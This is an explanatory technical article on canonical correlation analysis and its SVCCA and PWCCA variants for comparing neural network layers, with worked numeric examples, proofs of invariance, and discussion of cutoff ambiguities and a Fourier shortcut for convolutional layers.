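# Canonical correlation analysis, SVCCA and PWCCA for comparing neural networks

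## What is compared when two layers are compared

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical method for measuring how closely two sets of variables move together. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare two layers, taken from one neural network or from two. Each layer's activity is one set of variables, recorded while the same inputs run through both layers. CCA finds a direction in each layer such that the activity along the two directions correlates as strongly as possible, then finds a second pair of directions, and so on. The average of these correlations is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

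Neuroscientists had already used CCA to compare modelled with measured brain activity when *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep networks. Its method, singular vector CCA, first discards the directions along which a layer hardly varies. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), introduced by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), weights each correlation by how much of the layer its direction accounts for. All three methods start from a table of numbers.

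### Neurons as columns, layers as subspaces

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The activations of a layer's p neurons on n inputs form the layer's activation matrix, which has n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per neuron. For two layers, the same n inputs give two matrices, X and Y. Their rows correspond because the inputs are the same, but their columns do not correspond and may differ in number.

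Before comparing two layers, one centers each matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, points out that this step assumes two layers should count as the same if they differ only by a constant added to each neuron.

Each row of the matrix holds everything the layer computes for one input, which is what most people mean by a "representation". Raghu and colleagues use the columns instead, each of which holds one neuron's responses. They reason that a full description of a neuron would be a lookup table of its output on every possible input. No one can build that table, and most of it would concern meaningless inputs. So they treat a neuron as the vector of its n responses to a finite dataset, such as a set of natural images. A layer is then the subspace that its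 neurons' vectors span, which contains every response pattern that a weighted sum of its neurons can produce.

A column has n entries whichever network it came from, so neurons from a narrow layer and a wide one are points in the same space. Every result depends on the chosen inputs, since a different dataset gives different vectors.

### A small picture in numbers

Take a layer with two neurons, A and B, and four inputs.

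| Input | A | B | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

The variance of a neuron is the average of its squared centered activations, here 10 for both A and B. Covariance is the average of the products of two neurons' centered activations, here 8. It is positive because A and B tend to lie above their means on the same inputs. Correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so 8/10 = 0.8. Doubling every activation of A would double the covariance but not change the correlation. Once the columns are centered, correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 37 degrees for A and B.

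A and B mostly rise and fall together, so describing this layer with two columns is partly redundant. Their scaled sum, (A + B)/√2, has variance 18, and their scaled difference, (A − B)/√2, has variance 2. These are the layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Keeping only the first preserves 90% of the total variance of 20.

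The singular value decomposition finds these directions in one computation by factoring the centered matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V give each principal component's weights on the neurons (here equal weights for the sum and opposite weights for the difference). The columns of U give each component's response pattern over the inputs, scaled to length one. For the first component, this pattern is (½, ½, −½, −½). The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which are the lengths of these patterns before scaling. Their squares, 72 and 8, equal the number of inputs times each component's variance. The columns of U span the same subspace as the columns of X, but are perpendicular to each other.

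### Why neurons cannot be paired off

Two networks that started from different random weights can't be compared by matching neuron 1 of the first with neuron 1 of the second, even if they have the same design and were trained on the same data.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) contains a proof of this for fully connected and convolutional layers. The proof also covers the gradient updates, so the reordered network continues to learn in the same way. Random initialization doesn't favour any order over another. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that subtracting one activation matrix from the other would therefore show a large difference between a layer and a shuffled copy of itself.

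If two layers differed only in the order of their neurons, finding the right reordering would make them match. Li, Yosinski and colleagues searched for such a reordering in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network was a slightly modified version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. The networks differed only in their random initialization, and their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

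A convolutional layer slides each of its filters over the whole image, and the outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. Li and colleagues treated each channel as one neuron. They computed the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, over the validation images and all positions. They then paired neurons both by matching each neuron to its most correlated partner, allowing partners to be reused, and by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation.

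Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts, while others had best correlations of only around 0.3. Even when several neurons could share a partner, 17% of conv1 neurons in the first network had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. Matching clearly worsens from conv1 to conv4, but the paper also describes conv5 as one of the two best-matched layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% figure. The choice of correlation does not seem to explain the missing matches. Repeating the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, left seven of the eight best conv1 pairs unchanged.

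A neuron in one network may have no match in a second network because the second network never learned what that neuron detects, or because it learned the same thing but represents it across its neurons differently. Li and colleagues imagine one network covering a subspace of human faces with six filters and another covering the same subspace with five, so that a one-to-one matching must leave one filter unmatched.

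The small example shows how this can happen even when both layers have the same number of neurons. Suppose a second network has neurons C = (3, 3, −3, −3) and D = (1, −1, 1, −1) on the same four inputs. C is half the sum of A and B, and D is half their difference. The two layers span the same subspace, so a linear map turns either into the other without loss. But C correlates at 0.95 with both A and B, while D correlates at only 0.32 with A and −0.32 with B, so the best one-to-one matching has one good pair and one poor pair.

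To see which of the two readings applied, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 out of 96 neurons gave a good trade-off between accuracy and sparseness in conv1, as did an average of 2.5 out of 256 in conv2. Many neurons without a single counterpart therefore had a small group of counterparts. Li and colleagues conclude that separately trained networks share low-dimensional subspaces but span them with different basis vectors, that is, different neurons. The prediction evidence comes only from the first two layers. In conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

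In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) later looked for groups of neurons in two networks such that each group could approximately reproduce the other by linear combination. According to Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, even the largest such groups in intermediate layers were very small. Matching whole subspaces is sounder than matching neurons, but the subspaces may still not match.

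### What one score is for

A similarity score, or similarity index, is a function s(X, Y) that takes two activation matrices with the same rows and returns one number. A single number is useful largely because there are so many pairs of layers to compare. Two ten-layer networks already give a hundred pairs, and a study of training multiplies that by the number of saved checkpoints. Nobody can inspect that many lists of correlations, but a grid of single numbers fits in one picture. Kornblith and colleagues want such a number to help answer whether networks with the same architecture learn similar representations from different initializations, whether layers of one architecture correspond to layers of another, and how much the training dataset matters.

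The score s(X, Y) should not depend on the order of the neurons, and it is convenient if it equals s(Y, X). Williams and colleagues note that ordinary linear regression is not symmetric in this way, because the share of variance that Y explains in X generally differs from the share that X explains in Y.

Comparing two layers also requires deciding which changes to a layer to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues formalize this as choosing a group of transformations under which two layers are equivalent, then using a score that is invariant to exactly those transformations. The smallest sensible group contains only reorderings of the neurons. CCA is invariant to a much larger group, all invertible linear maps, which includes any mixing, rotation or stretching of the neurons that can be undone. This follows from treating a layer as a subspace, because such a map changes the basis but not the subspace.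 CCA therefore treats the layer with neurons A and B and the layer with neurons C and D as a perfect match.

This may not be the right choice, and there may be no single right one. Kornblith and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should capture. According to Williams and colleagues, people often read the scores only as rankings, such as network A being more like B than like C.

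Comparing inner layers also does not replace comparing how networks behave. Klabunde and colleagues stress that two networks can give similar outputs while their inner layers differ. A high similarity score on one set of inputs does not show that the networks would behave alike on others, or even that their representations would score as similar under a measure with different invariances.

### Two ways to flatten a convolutional layer

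So far, each neuron in a layer has given one number per input. A convolutional layer gives c channels for each image, and each channel is a grid of numbers with height h and width w. There are two natural ways to arrange the outputs for d images in a matrix, and they give very different shapes.

One can treat every position in the grid as a separate example. The matrix then has h·w·d rows and c columns, and a "neuron" is a whole channel, as it was for Li and colleagues. Alternatively, one can treat each channel at each position as its own neuron, which gives d rows and h·w·c columns. The conv1 layer of Li and colleagues has 96 channels on a 55 × 55 grid, so a thousand images give a matrix of 3,025,000 rows and 96 columns under the first arrangement, and 1,000 rows and 290,400 columns under the second. The ratio of rows to columns strongly affects CCA scores.

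Treating positions as examples requires row 500 of X and row 500 of Y to correspond to the same patch of the same image. Raghu and colleagues assume this when X and Y are the same layer, either at two points in training or in two networks with different initializations. Williams and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they compared convolutional layers across two networks by sliding one grid over the other. The best alignment was usually close to no shift.

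For layers at different depths, or in different architectures, the assumption does not hold. If the grids differ in size, the row counts do not match and the computation cannot be done. Klabunde and colleagues mention enlarging the smaller grid, but equal row counts are not enough, because a position deep in the network depends on a larger patch of the image than the same position near the input. Raghu and colleagues therefore flatten the grids in these cases, since the rows of flattened matrices only need to refer to the same images.

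Flattening loses the layout of the image, because each position becomes a separate column and the score ignores the order of columns. Williams and colleagues show this with toy data, in which flattened scores do not distinguish images with scrambled pixels from images with coherent shapes. They propose a measure for convolutional layers that ignores shifts of the whole grid but not scrambling of its positions.

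CCA also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the covariance between every pair of columns. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation with a discrete Fourier transform, which re-expresses each channel's grid as a sum of waves. The transform leaves the canonical correlations unchanged and makes most of the covariances zero. For conv1 above, only 3,025 separate blocks of 96 × 96 remain. The proof assumes that the convolutions wrap around at the image edges and that the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image. Real datasets don't contain all these copies, but when Raghu and colleagues checked one channel of an ImageNet-trained network without adding them, the covariances that should have been zero were already close to zero.

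## How canonical correlation analysis finds matched directions

Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, devised CCA for data where each case has two groups of measurements. His examples include mental test scores and physical measurements of the same people, and the wind at two places, where each reading has two components. One can correlate every test with every physical measurement, but it is hard to tell from the resulting table how many separate relations between mind and body the data contain.

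Hotelling also wanted relations that don't depend on which of several equivalent sets of measurements an investigator records. One investigator might record shoulder height and the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head, while another records shoulder height and full stature. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so both should have the same relation to the mental tests.

In 1875, the French mathematician Camille Jordan had already used a list of angles to describe how two flat spaces lie relative to each other. Hotelling's correlations are the cosines of such angles.

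### The objective

Let X have p columns and Y have q columns, with X the narrower layer if the widths differ. A direction in X is a list w of p weights, one per neuron. The product Xw is then a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, with one value per input. A list v of q weights does the same for Y. CCA starts by solving

maximize corr(Xw, Yv) over all w and v.

The maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁, and the two weighted sums that reach it are the first pair of canonical variables. The search then repeats, but each new weighted sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same set, X or Y. Without this restriction, the search would return the same pair every time. The search ends when the narrower layer has no directions left, which gives p correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ ρₚ.

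Tripling all the weights in w triples Xw but doesn't change the correlation, so the amount of variance along a direction does not affect the search. This is the main difference from principal components, which depend on variance alone.

Hotelling fixed the variance of each weighted sum at 1, differentiated the correlation, and arrived at a polynomial equation of degree p + q. Its roots are the canonical correlations, their negatives, and q − p zeros. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) uses the singular value decomposition instead, which gives the same correlations with less work.

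### Whitening, then one decomposition

Three covariance matrices hold everything CCA needs from the data. They are Σxx = XᵀX/n for the neurons of X among themselves, Σyy = YᵀY/n for those of Y, and Σxy = XᵀY/n for the neurons of X against those of Y. (A Σ with two subscripts is always a covariance matrix here, unlike the plain Σ that held singular values earlier.) In these terms

corr(Xw, Yv) = wᵀΣxy v / ( √(wᵀΣxx w) · √(vᵀΣyy v) ).

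The denominator makes this awkward because it depends on how each layer's neurons covary with each other. Whitening a layer removes that dependence by replacing its neurons with weighted sums that are uncorrelated with one another and each have variance 1.

The matrix that does this for X is Σxx^(−1/2). To build it, write Σxx = VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are the weights of the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances. Then replace each variance λ by 1/√λ. Multiplying X by the result amounts to expressing the layer in its principal components, dividing each component by its standard deviation, and rotating back. The whitened layer XΣxx^(−1/2) has covariance matrix

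Σxx^(−1/2) Σxx Σxx^(−1/2) = I,

the identity matrix, as intended.

Now write the weights as w = Σxx^(−1/2)a and v = Σyy^(−1/2)b. Since the square-root matrices are invertible, searching over a and b covers exactly the same directions as searching over w and v. The correlation becomes

corr(Xw, Yv) = aᵀMb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), with M = Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2).

The matrix M has p rows and q columns. Its entry in row i and column j is the correlation between the i-th whitened neuron of X and the j-th whitened neuron of Y.

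The last step factors M as PDRᵀ, where D is diagonal and holds the singular values d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … ≥ dₚ, and the columns of P and of R are perpendicular vectors of length one. Only the directions of a and b matter, so take both to have length one, and let α = Pᵀa and β = Rᵀb. Neither α nor β is longer than one, and

aᵀMb = d₁α₁β₁ + d₂α₂β₂ + … ≤ d₁(|α₁β₁| + |α₂β₂| + …) ≤ d₁.

The final inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two lengths. Choosing a as the first column of P and b as the first column of R makes aᵀMb equal to d₁, so ρ₁ = d₁.

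For the second pair, the covariance between a new sum Xw and the earlier sum Xw₁ is wᵀΣxx w₁, which equals aᵀa₁. The two sums are therefore uncorrelated when a is perpendicular to a₁, so α₁ = 0, and β₁ = 0 for the same reason. The term with d₁ drops out, and the largest correlation still possible is d₂. By the same argument for later pairs, the canonical correlations are the singular values of M, from largest to smallest. The weights of the i-th pair are wᵢ = Σxx^(−1/2)pᵢ and vᵢ = Σyy^(−1/2)rᵢ, where pᵢ and rᵢ are the i-th columns of P and R.

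The restriction applied only to sums within the same layer, but the i-th canonical variable of X is also uncorrelated with every canonical variable of Y except the i-th, because pᵢᵀMrⱼ is zero whenever i and j differ. Hotelling proved this from his own equations. The table of correlations between the two layers, which is full for the original neurons, can therefore be nonzero only on the diagonal for the canonical variables. Each canonical variable has exactly one partner in the other network, unless its correlation is zero or tied with another, whereas individual neurons rarely do.

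Swapping X and Y replaces M with its transpose, which has the same singular values, so CCA treats X and Y symmetrically. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (Wang, Smallwood and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, stresses this symmetry as the feature that separates CCA from regression.

### The same numbers as angles

CCA can also be stated entirely in terms of the subspaces that the two layers span. An orthonormal basis of a subspace is a set of perpendicular vectors of length one that span it, and one such basis for the subspace of X is

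Qx = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2).

This is the whitened layer divided by √n. With Qy defined in the same way, the factors of n cancel in the product:

QxᵀQy = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2) = M.

The canonical correlations are the singular values of QxᵀQy, where the columns of Qx and Qy are orthonormal bases for the two layers' subspaces. Any orthonormal bases of these subspaces give the same correlations, because changing the basis multiplies Qx or Qy by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the singular values of QxᵀQy unchanged. In practice, one can use the columns of U from the singular value decomposition of each layer, without forming a covariance matrix.

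Every unit vector in the subspace of X has the form Qx a, where a is a unit vector, and every unit vector in the subspace of Y has the form Qy b, where b is a unit vector. The inner product of two such vectors, aᵀQxᵀQy b, is the cosine of the angle between them. Maximizing the correlation therefore means finding the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in the other. The later canonical correlations are the cosines of the next smallest angles, found among lines perpendicular to those already used. Mathematicians call all these angles principal angles.

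Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, note that the principal angles are always unique, but the vectors that realize them may not be. If two canonical correlations are equal, applying the same rotation to the two corresponding directions in each layer gives two equally good matches. Scores built from the correlations are therefore well defined even when individual directions are not, but it would be unwise to interpret a direction on its own if its correlation equals another's.

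Hotelling observed that two subspaces share a line when one correlation is 1, and a plane when two correlations are 1. If every correlation is 0, the subspaces are completely perpendicular, and no weighted sum of one layer's neurons correlates with any neuron of the other. The number of correlations above zero is the number of independent components the two layers have in common.

### Two ways to average

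A layer with 200 neurons can produce 200 canonical correlations, and a similarity score has to reduce them to one number. Two averages are in common use:

mean CCA similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

mean squared CCA similarity = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p

Raghu and colleagues used the plain mean for neural networks. Statisticians have used the squared version for longer, and also call it Yanai's GCD measure. Its numerator, the sum of the squares, appears in statistical packages as Pillai's trace.

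The squared version is easier to compute, because the squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. One can square every entry of QxᵀQy, add them up and divide by p, without finding the matched directions. It is also simpler to interpret. Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals the share of variance explained when a linear regression predicts the columns of Qx from Y, which is the average fraction of a whitened neuron's variance that can be predicted from the other layer.

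The mean correlation and the mean squared correlation can rank pairs of layers differently. Correlations of 1 and 0 have the same mean as correlations of 0.5 and 0.5, but their mean square is 0.5 rather than 0.25. When the means are equal, the mean square is higher for a few strong correlations than for many moderate ones.

Both averages divide by the width of the narrower layer. A layer of 10 neurons whose subspace lies inside that of a layer of 500 neurons therefore gets the maximum score of 1, although most of the wide layer has no counterpart in the narrow one. A score of 1 means that one layer's subspace contains the other's, and the two subspaces are equal only if they have the same dimension.

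Hotelling summarized the canonical correlations by their product, which he called the vector correlation. This product would be of little use for comparing networks, because a single correlation of 0 makes it 0 and a hundred correlations of 0.9 make it about 0.00003.

### Why invertible maps change nothing

Suppose that someone mixes the neurons of X by an invertible matrix S, so that the layer becomes XS, and mixes those of Y by an invertible matrix T. Every weighted sum Xw that the old layer could produce is still available, since

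Xw = (XS)(S⁻¹w).

Conversely, (XS)w is the weighted sum of the old neurons with weights Sw. The old and new layers can produce exactly the same set of weighted sums, and the same holds for Y and YT. The CCA objective and its restrictions refer only to these sums, so the search has the same candidates and the same solution. All the canonical correlations stay the same, as do the canonical variables when no correlations are tied. Only the weights change, from w to S⁻¹w and from v to T⁻¹v. ∎

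Orthonormal bases give a second proof, which Kornblith and colleagues use in a more general form. Write X = QxK, where K is invertible. If Q′ is an orthonormal basis for the mixed layer, so that XS = Q′K′, then Q′ = QxO with O = KS(K′)⁻¹. Both bases have perpendicular columns of length one, so

OᵀO = OᵀQxᵀQxO = Q′ᵀQ′ = I,

and O is orthogonal. However violently S stretches the layer, the change to the whitened layer is at most a rotation or reflection. Singular values are blind to those.

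The invariance can fail when a transformation changes the subspace. A matrix that is not invertible, such as one that deletes a neuron, can shrink the subspace and so change the correlations. A nonlinear function applied to each neuron can also move the subspace.

Hotelling also proved the converse, that any quantity computed from the covariances and unchanged by every invertible linear map of each set must be a function of the canonical correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ only. This holds because the canonical transformations of both sets leave these as the only correlations not fixed at 0 or 1. The unweighted mean, mean square and product of the canonical correlations are all invariant in this way. A score that uses any other information about the covariances, such as how much variance lies along each direction, changes under some of these maps.

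Hotelling developed the method to achieve this invariance. Morcos and colleagues argue that it suits neural networks especially well because a layer's output typically passes through another linear map before anything uses it, but this is disputed.

### Four inputs worked by hand

Take four inputs and three response patterns, each with mean zero and length one:

e₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

e₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

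e₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The three patterns are perpendicular. The first two are the patterns of the sum and the difference of neurons A and B in the earlier small example. In case A, layer X has two neurons with responses 10e₁ and e₂, and layer Y has two neurons with responses 10e₁ and 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃. The columns of X are therefore (5, 5, −5, −5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and those of Y are (5, 5, −5, −5) and (0.7, −0.7, −0.1, 0.1).

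Within each layer the two columns are perpendicular, so Σxx and Σyy are both diagonal, with entries 100/4 = 25 and 1/4 = 0.25. Between the layers, the two first columns have covariance 25, the two second columns have covariance 0.6/4 = 0.15, and the other two covariances are zero. Whitening divides the first column of each layer by √25 = 5 and the second by √0.25 = 0.5. The diagonal entries of M are therefore

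25/(5 · 5) = 1 and 0.15/(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.6,

with zeros elsewhere. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6, the mean is 0.8 and the mean square is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68.

In case B, the factor of 10 multiplies the second column of each layer instead of the first. The variances of the columns become 0.25 and 25, and the covariances between matching columns become 0.25 and 15. Whitening gives 0.25/(0.5 · 0.5) = 1 and 15/(5 · 5) = 0.6, the same as before.

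| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of X | 10e₁ and e₂ | e₁ and 10e₂ |
| Neurons of Y | 10e₁ and 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃ | e₁ and 6e₂ + 8e₃ |
| Share of each layer's variance along e₁ | 99% | 1% |
| Canonical correlations | 1 and 0.6 | 1 and 0.6 |
| Mean CCA similarity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared CCA similarity | 0.68 | 0.68 |

This follows from the proof of invariance, since multiplying the first column of a layer by 1/10 and the second by 10 is an invertible map that turns case A into case B. But the perfectly correlated pattern makes up 99% of the layers' variance in case A and only 1% in case B, where the rest is only partly correlated. SVCCA and PWCCA are attempts to make a score sensitive to that difference.

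CCA ranks successive pairs by correlation. Wang, Smallwood and colleagues make a common mistake in their tutorial when they say that the pairs are ranked by explained variance, as principal components are. In case B, the top pair accounts for 1% of the variance in each layer, and the bottom pair accounts for the other 99% of the variance in X.

Geometrically, each layer spans a plane. The two planes share the line through e₁ and meet there at an angle of about 53 degrees, whose cosine is 0.6. Centered responses to four inputs lie in a space of only three dimensions, where two planes through the origin always share at least a line. So with only four inputs, any two layers that each span a plane would have a canonical correlation of 1.

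Whitening only required division because the columns were already perpendicular, but it has to do more when the neurons are mixed. If we replace X's two neurons in case A with their sum and difference, 10e₁ + e₂ and 10e₁ − e₂, the new neurons correlate with each other at 99/101, or 0.98. Each correlates at 0.995 with Y's first neuron but at only 0.06 or −0.06 with Y's second. Comparing neurons one at a time would give little sign that X is related to Y's second neuron.

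Whitening the mixed layer gives the columns √2·(1, 0, 0, −1) and √2·(0, 1, −1, 0), which have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Their correlations with the whitened neurons of Y form the matrix

M = [ 0.71  0.42 ; 0.71  −0.42 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Neither 1 nor 0.6 appears in it. But its two columns are perpendicular, and in that case the singular values are simply the lengths of the columns, √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and √(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.6. The squared entries add up to 1.36, and half of that is again 0.68.

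### Nearly singular layers

Whitening divides by the standard deviation of every principal component, however small. If two neurons are exact copies, or one never responds, some component has zero variance, so Σxx has no inverse and the formula can't be used. Hotelling ruled this out by assuming that no fixed linear relation held among the variables. Problems caused by a tiny variance are harder to notice, because the formula still returns an answer.

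Suppose the second neuron of X in case A responds with 0.001e₂ instead of e₂. In exact arithmetic, the second correlation is still 0.6. Now suppose an error adds 0.001e₃ to that neuron's responses, which is one ten-thousandth of the length of the first neuron's responses. After whitening, the second neuron points halfway between e₂ and e₃, and its correlation with 0.6e₂ + 0.8e₃ is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.99. If the error has the opposite sign, the correlation is 0.14. The mean CCA similarity is therefore 0.995 or 0.57, depending on the sign of an error too small to see in a plot of the activations.

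A layer's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, measures this danger. It is 10 in the original example and 10,000 here. Björck and Golub showed that the sensitivity of the principal angles to small errors is essentially the larger of the two layers' condition numbers. Forming covariance matrices loses further accuracy because it squares these condition numbers. Working from orthonormal bases avoids that further loss, but it cannot remove the original sensitivity, which is inherent in CCA.

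The usual remedy is the canonical ridge, which Vinod proposed in 1976. It adds a constant to the diagonals of Σxx and Σyy before inverting them, so that no direction has a variance close to zero. The singular values then shrink as the constant grows and are no longer the correlations between the matched directions. Kornblith and colleagues therefore rescale the singular values before using them as a score, and they consider having to choose the constant a drawback for exploratory work.

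## How SVCCA and PWCCA play down low-variance directions

A plain average of canonical correlations gives every direction equal weight, so cases A and B in the worked example scored the same, even though the perfectly correlated pattern dominates the layers only in case A.

Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three imaginary subspaces. Subspace A has 50 dimensions. Subspace B has 200, of which it shares 50 with subspace A, and the other 150 are noise. Subspace C also has 200 and shares 50 with subspace A, but its other 150 carry useful information. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations when subspace A is compared with either of the others, although the shared dimensions include all the useful ones in subspace B and only a quarter of those in subspace C.

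SVCCA removes the noise before running CCA, which would leave subspace B with 50 dimensions and subspace C with 200. The average correlation would still be 1 in both comparisons, because it is taken over the 50 dimensions of subspace A. Removing noise does change the average when both layers are wide. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 directions exactly, and each has another 150 noise directions that correlate with nothing in the other layer. Their mean CCA similarity is 50/200 = 0.25, and removing the noise raises it to 1. If the 150 unshared directions are useful and vary strongly, SVCCA keeps them and the score remains 0.25.

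### The SVCCA algorithm

SVCCA uses low variance as the sign of noise. It has four steps:

1. Center each activation matrix and find its principal components with the singular value decomposition.
2. In each layer, keep the smallest number of leading components that together account for 99% of the variance. This number can differ between the layers.
3. Run CCA on the two sets of retained components.
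4. Average the canonical correlations.

Removing the weakest components also helps with nearly singular layers. In the earlier example of such a layer, an invisible error in one neuron moved the mean CCA similarity between 0.57 and 0.995. SVCCA drops that neuron's direction, so the error no longer affects the score, which is 1.

However, the cutoff removes all the noise only if the noise's total variance is very small. Suppose that in the layers with 50 shared and 150 noise directions, the shared directions all have the same variance, and so do the noise directions. SVCCA then drops every noise direction only if their standard deviation is less than about 6% of that of the shared directions. At 10%, it would keep 99 of the 150 noise directions.

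### Two readings of the 99% rule

In their main text, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. The formula in their appendix instead requires the singular values of the kept directions to add up to 99% of the sum of all singular values. The two rules differ because the variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value.

In case A, each layer has singular values 10 and 1. The first component holds 100/101 = 99.01% of the variance, so the rule based on variance keeps only that one. The retained directions are identical in the two layers, so SVCCA gives 1.0. If the singular values are not squared, the first component accounts for only 10/11 = 91% of their sum. SVCCA then keeps both components and gives 0.8, the same as plain CCA.

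In case B, the rule based on variance keeps only the partly correlated direction and gives 0.6. The unsquared rule again keeps every direction and gives 0.8. So SVCCA distinguishes the two cases only if its definition is read as using the variance rule.

The score can also change abruptly at the cutoff. If the strong neurons in case A responded with 9.9e₁ instead of 10e₁, their share of the variance would fall to 98.99%. SVCCA would then keep both components, and the score would drop from 1.0 to 0.8.

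Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code repository for the SVCCA and PWCCA papers, does not show which rule the published experiments used. Its introductory tutorial, reproduced in notebook.community's *Introduction*, analyses a 500-neuron layer from a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The code divides the sum of the 20 largest singular values by the sum of all 500 and labels the result, 0.508, as the fraction of variance explained. This is the appendix's unsquared ratio, labelled with the main text's term. The true share of variance could be much larger. For example, if the top 20 singular values were equal to each other and the other 480 were equal to each other, the top 20 components would hold 96% of the variance.

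The tutorial then runs SVCCA with 20 components kept in each layer, instead of using a 99% rule. Ecco, a later software library, also takes the number of components as a setting. According to its documentation, a score of 1 means that the two activation matrices are linear transformations of each other. This is wrong once components have been dropped, because the layers in case A can score 1.0 even though neither is a linear transformation of the other.

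The repository's main CCA function has a threshold that is easy to mistake for the SVCCA cutoff, but it applies to the canonical correlations after CCA. By default it is 0.98, so the function averages only the largest correlations that together make up 98% of the sum of all the correlations. The mean it reports can therefore be higher than mean CCA similarity.

A smaller ambiguity is the divisor in the average. Raghu and colleagues' formula divides by the original size of the smaller layer, while Kornblith and colleagues and the tutorial divide by the number of retained components. Dividing by the original size would treat a dropped direction as one with no match, so case A would score 0.5 under the rule based on variance. The figures here use the number of retained components.

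### The Fourier shortcut for convolutional layers

A covariance matrix for the flattened conv1 layer described earlier would have about 84 billion entries. Approximate methods exist for matrices of this size, but Raghu and colleagues instead use the discrete Fourier transform to split the matrix into small blocks.

The shortcut relies on the dataset containing every shifted copy of every image, with wrap-around at the edges. Shifting all the images then gives the same dataset, so the covariance between two positions in a channel depends only on the distance and direction between them. A covariance matrix with this pattern is circulant, and the Fourier transform diagonalizes every circulant matrix.

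A channel with only two positions is enough to see why. Let neurons A and B from the small example at the start be the two positions. Each has variance 10, and their covariance is 8. The Fourier transform of two numbers is just their scaled sum and difference, (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. The covariance between these is half of

variance of A − covariance + covariance − variance of B = 10 − 8 + 8 − 10 = 0.

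The covariance cancels whatever its value, and the variances cancel because they are equal, which the symmetry guarantees.

If the layer has a second channel, its sum can covary with the first channel's sum but not with the first channel's difference. The 4 × 4 covariance matrix therefore splits into two 2 × 2 blocks, one for the sums and one for the differences. In general, c channels on a grid of height h and width w give hw blocks of size c × c, one for each wave pattern. One can whiten and decompose the blocks in parallel.

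Raghu and colleagues estimate that the direct computation scales as (hwc)^2.5 and the block computation as hw · c^2.5, so using blocks reduces the computation by a factor of (hw)^1.5, or about 166,000 for conv1's 55 × 55 grid. The transform adds little computation. It acts as a rotation of the activations, so it also preserves the layer's singular values, and SVCCA can apply its cutoff to the components of all blocks together.

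### Running a network on a few directions

SVCCA drops low-variance directions on the assumption that the network doesn't need them. Raghu and colleagues tested a related claim by projecting a layer's output onto a small subspace and measuring how well the rest of the network still worked.

*SVCCA: Singular Vector Canonical Correlation Analysis for Deep Learning Dynamics and Interpretability* compares two convolutional networks trained from different random initializations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper applies SVCCA to corresponding layers and ranks the matched directions. It then projects a layer's activations onto the top k directions, discarding everything outside their span, and passes the result to the next layer without retraining. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Keeping random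 neurons, or those with the highest activations, took far more than 25 to reach that accuracy.

The useful directions were also spread over many neurons. When Raghu and colleagues restricted the top 20 directions of one layer to the 100 neurons that contributed most to those directions, accuracy was lower than with the unrestricted directions. They infer that each direction involves at least five neurons on average.

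This is good evidence that the layer used only a small part of its available space, but weaker evidence that SVCCA is a good way to find that part, because both baselines kept individual neurons rather than the layer's own leading principal components. Keeping those components might have worked just as well, in which case matching against a second network would add nothing beyond sorting by variance.

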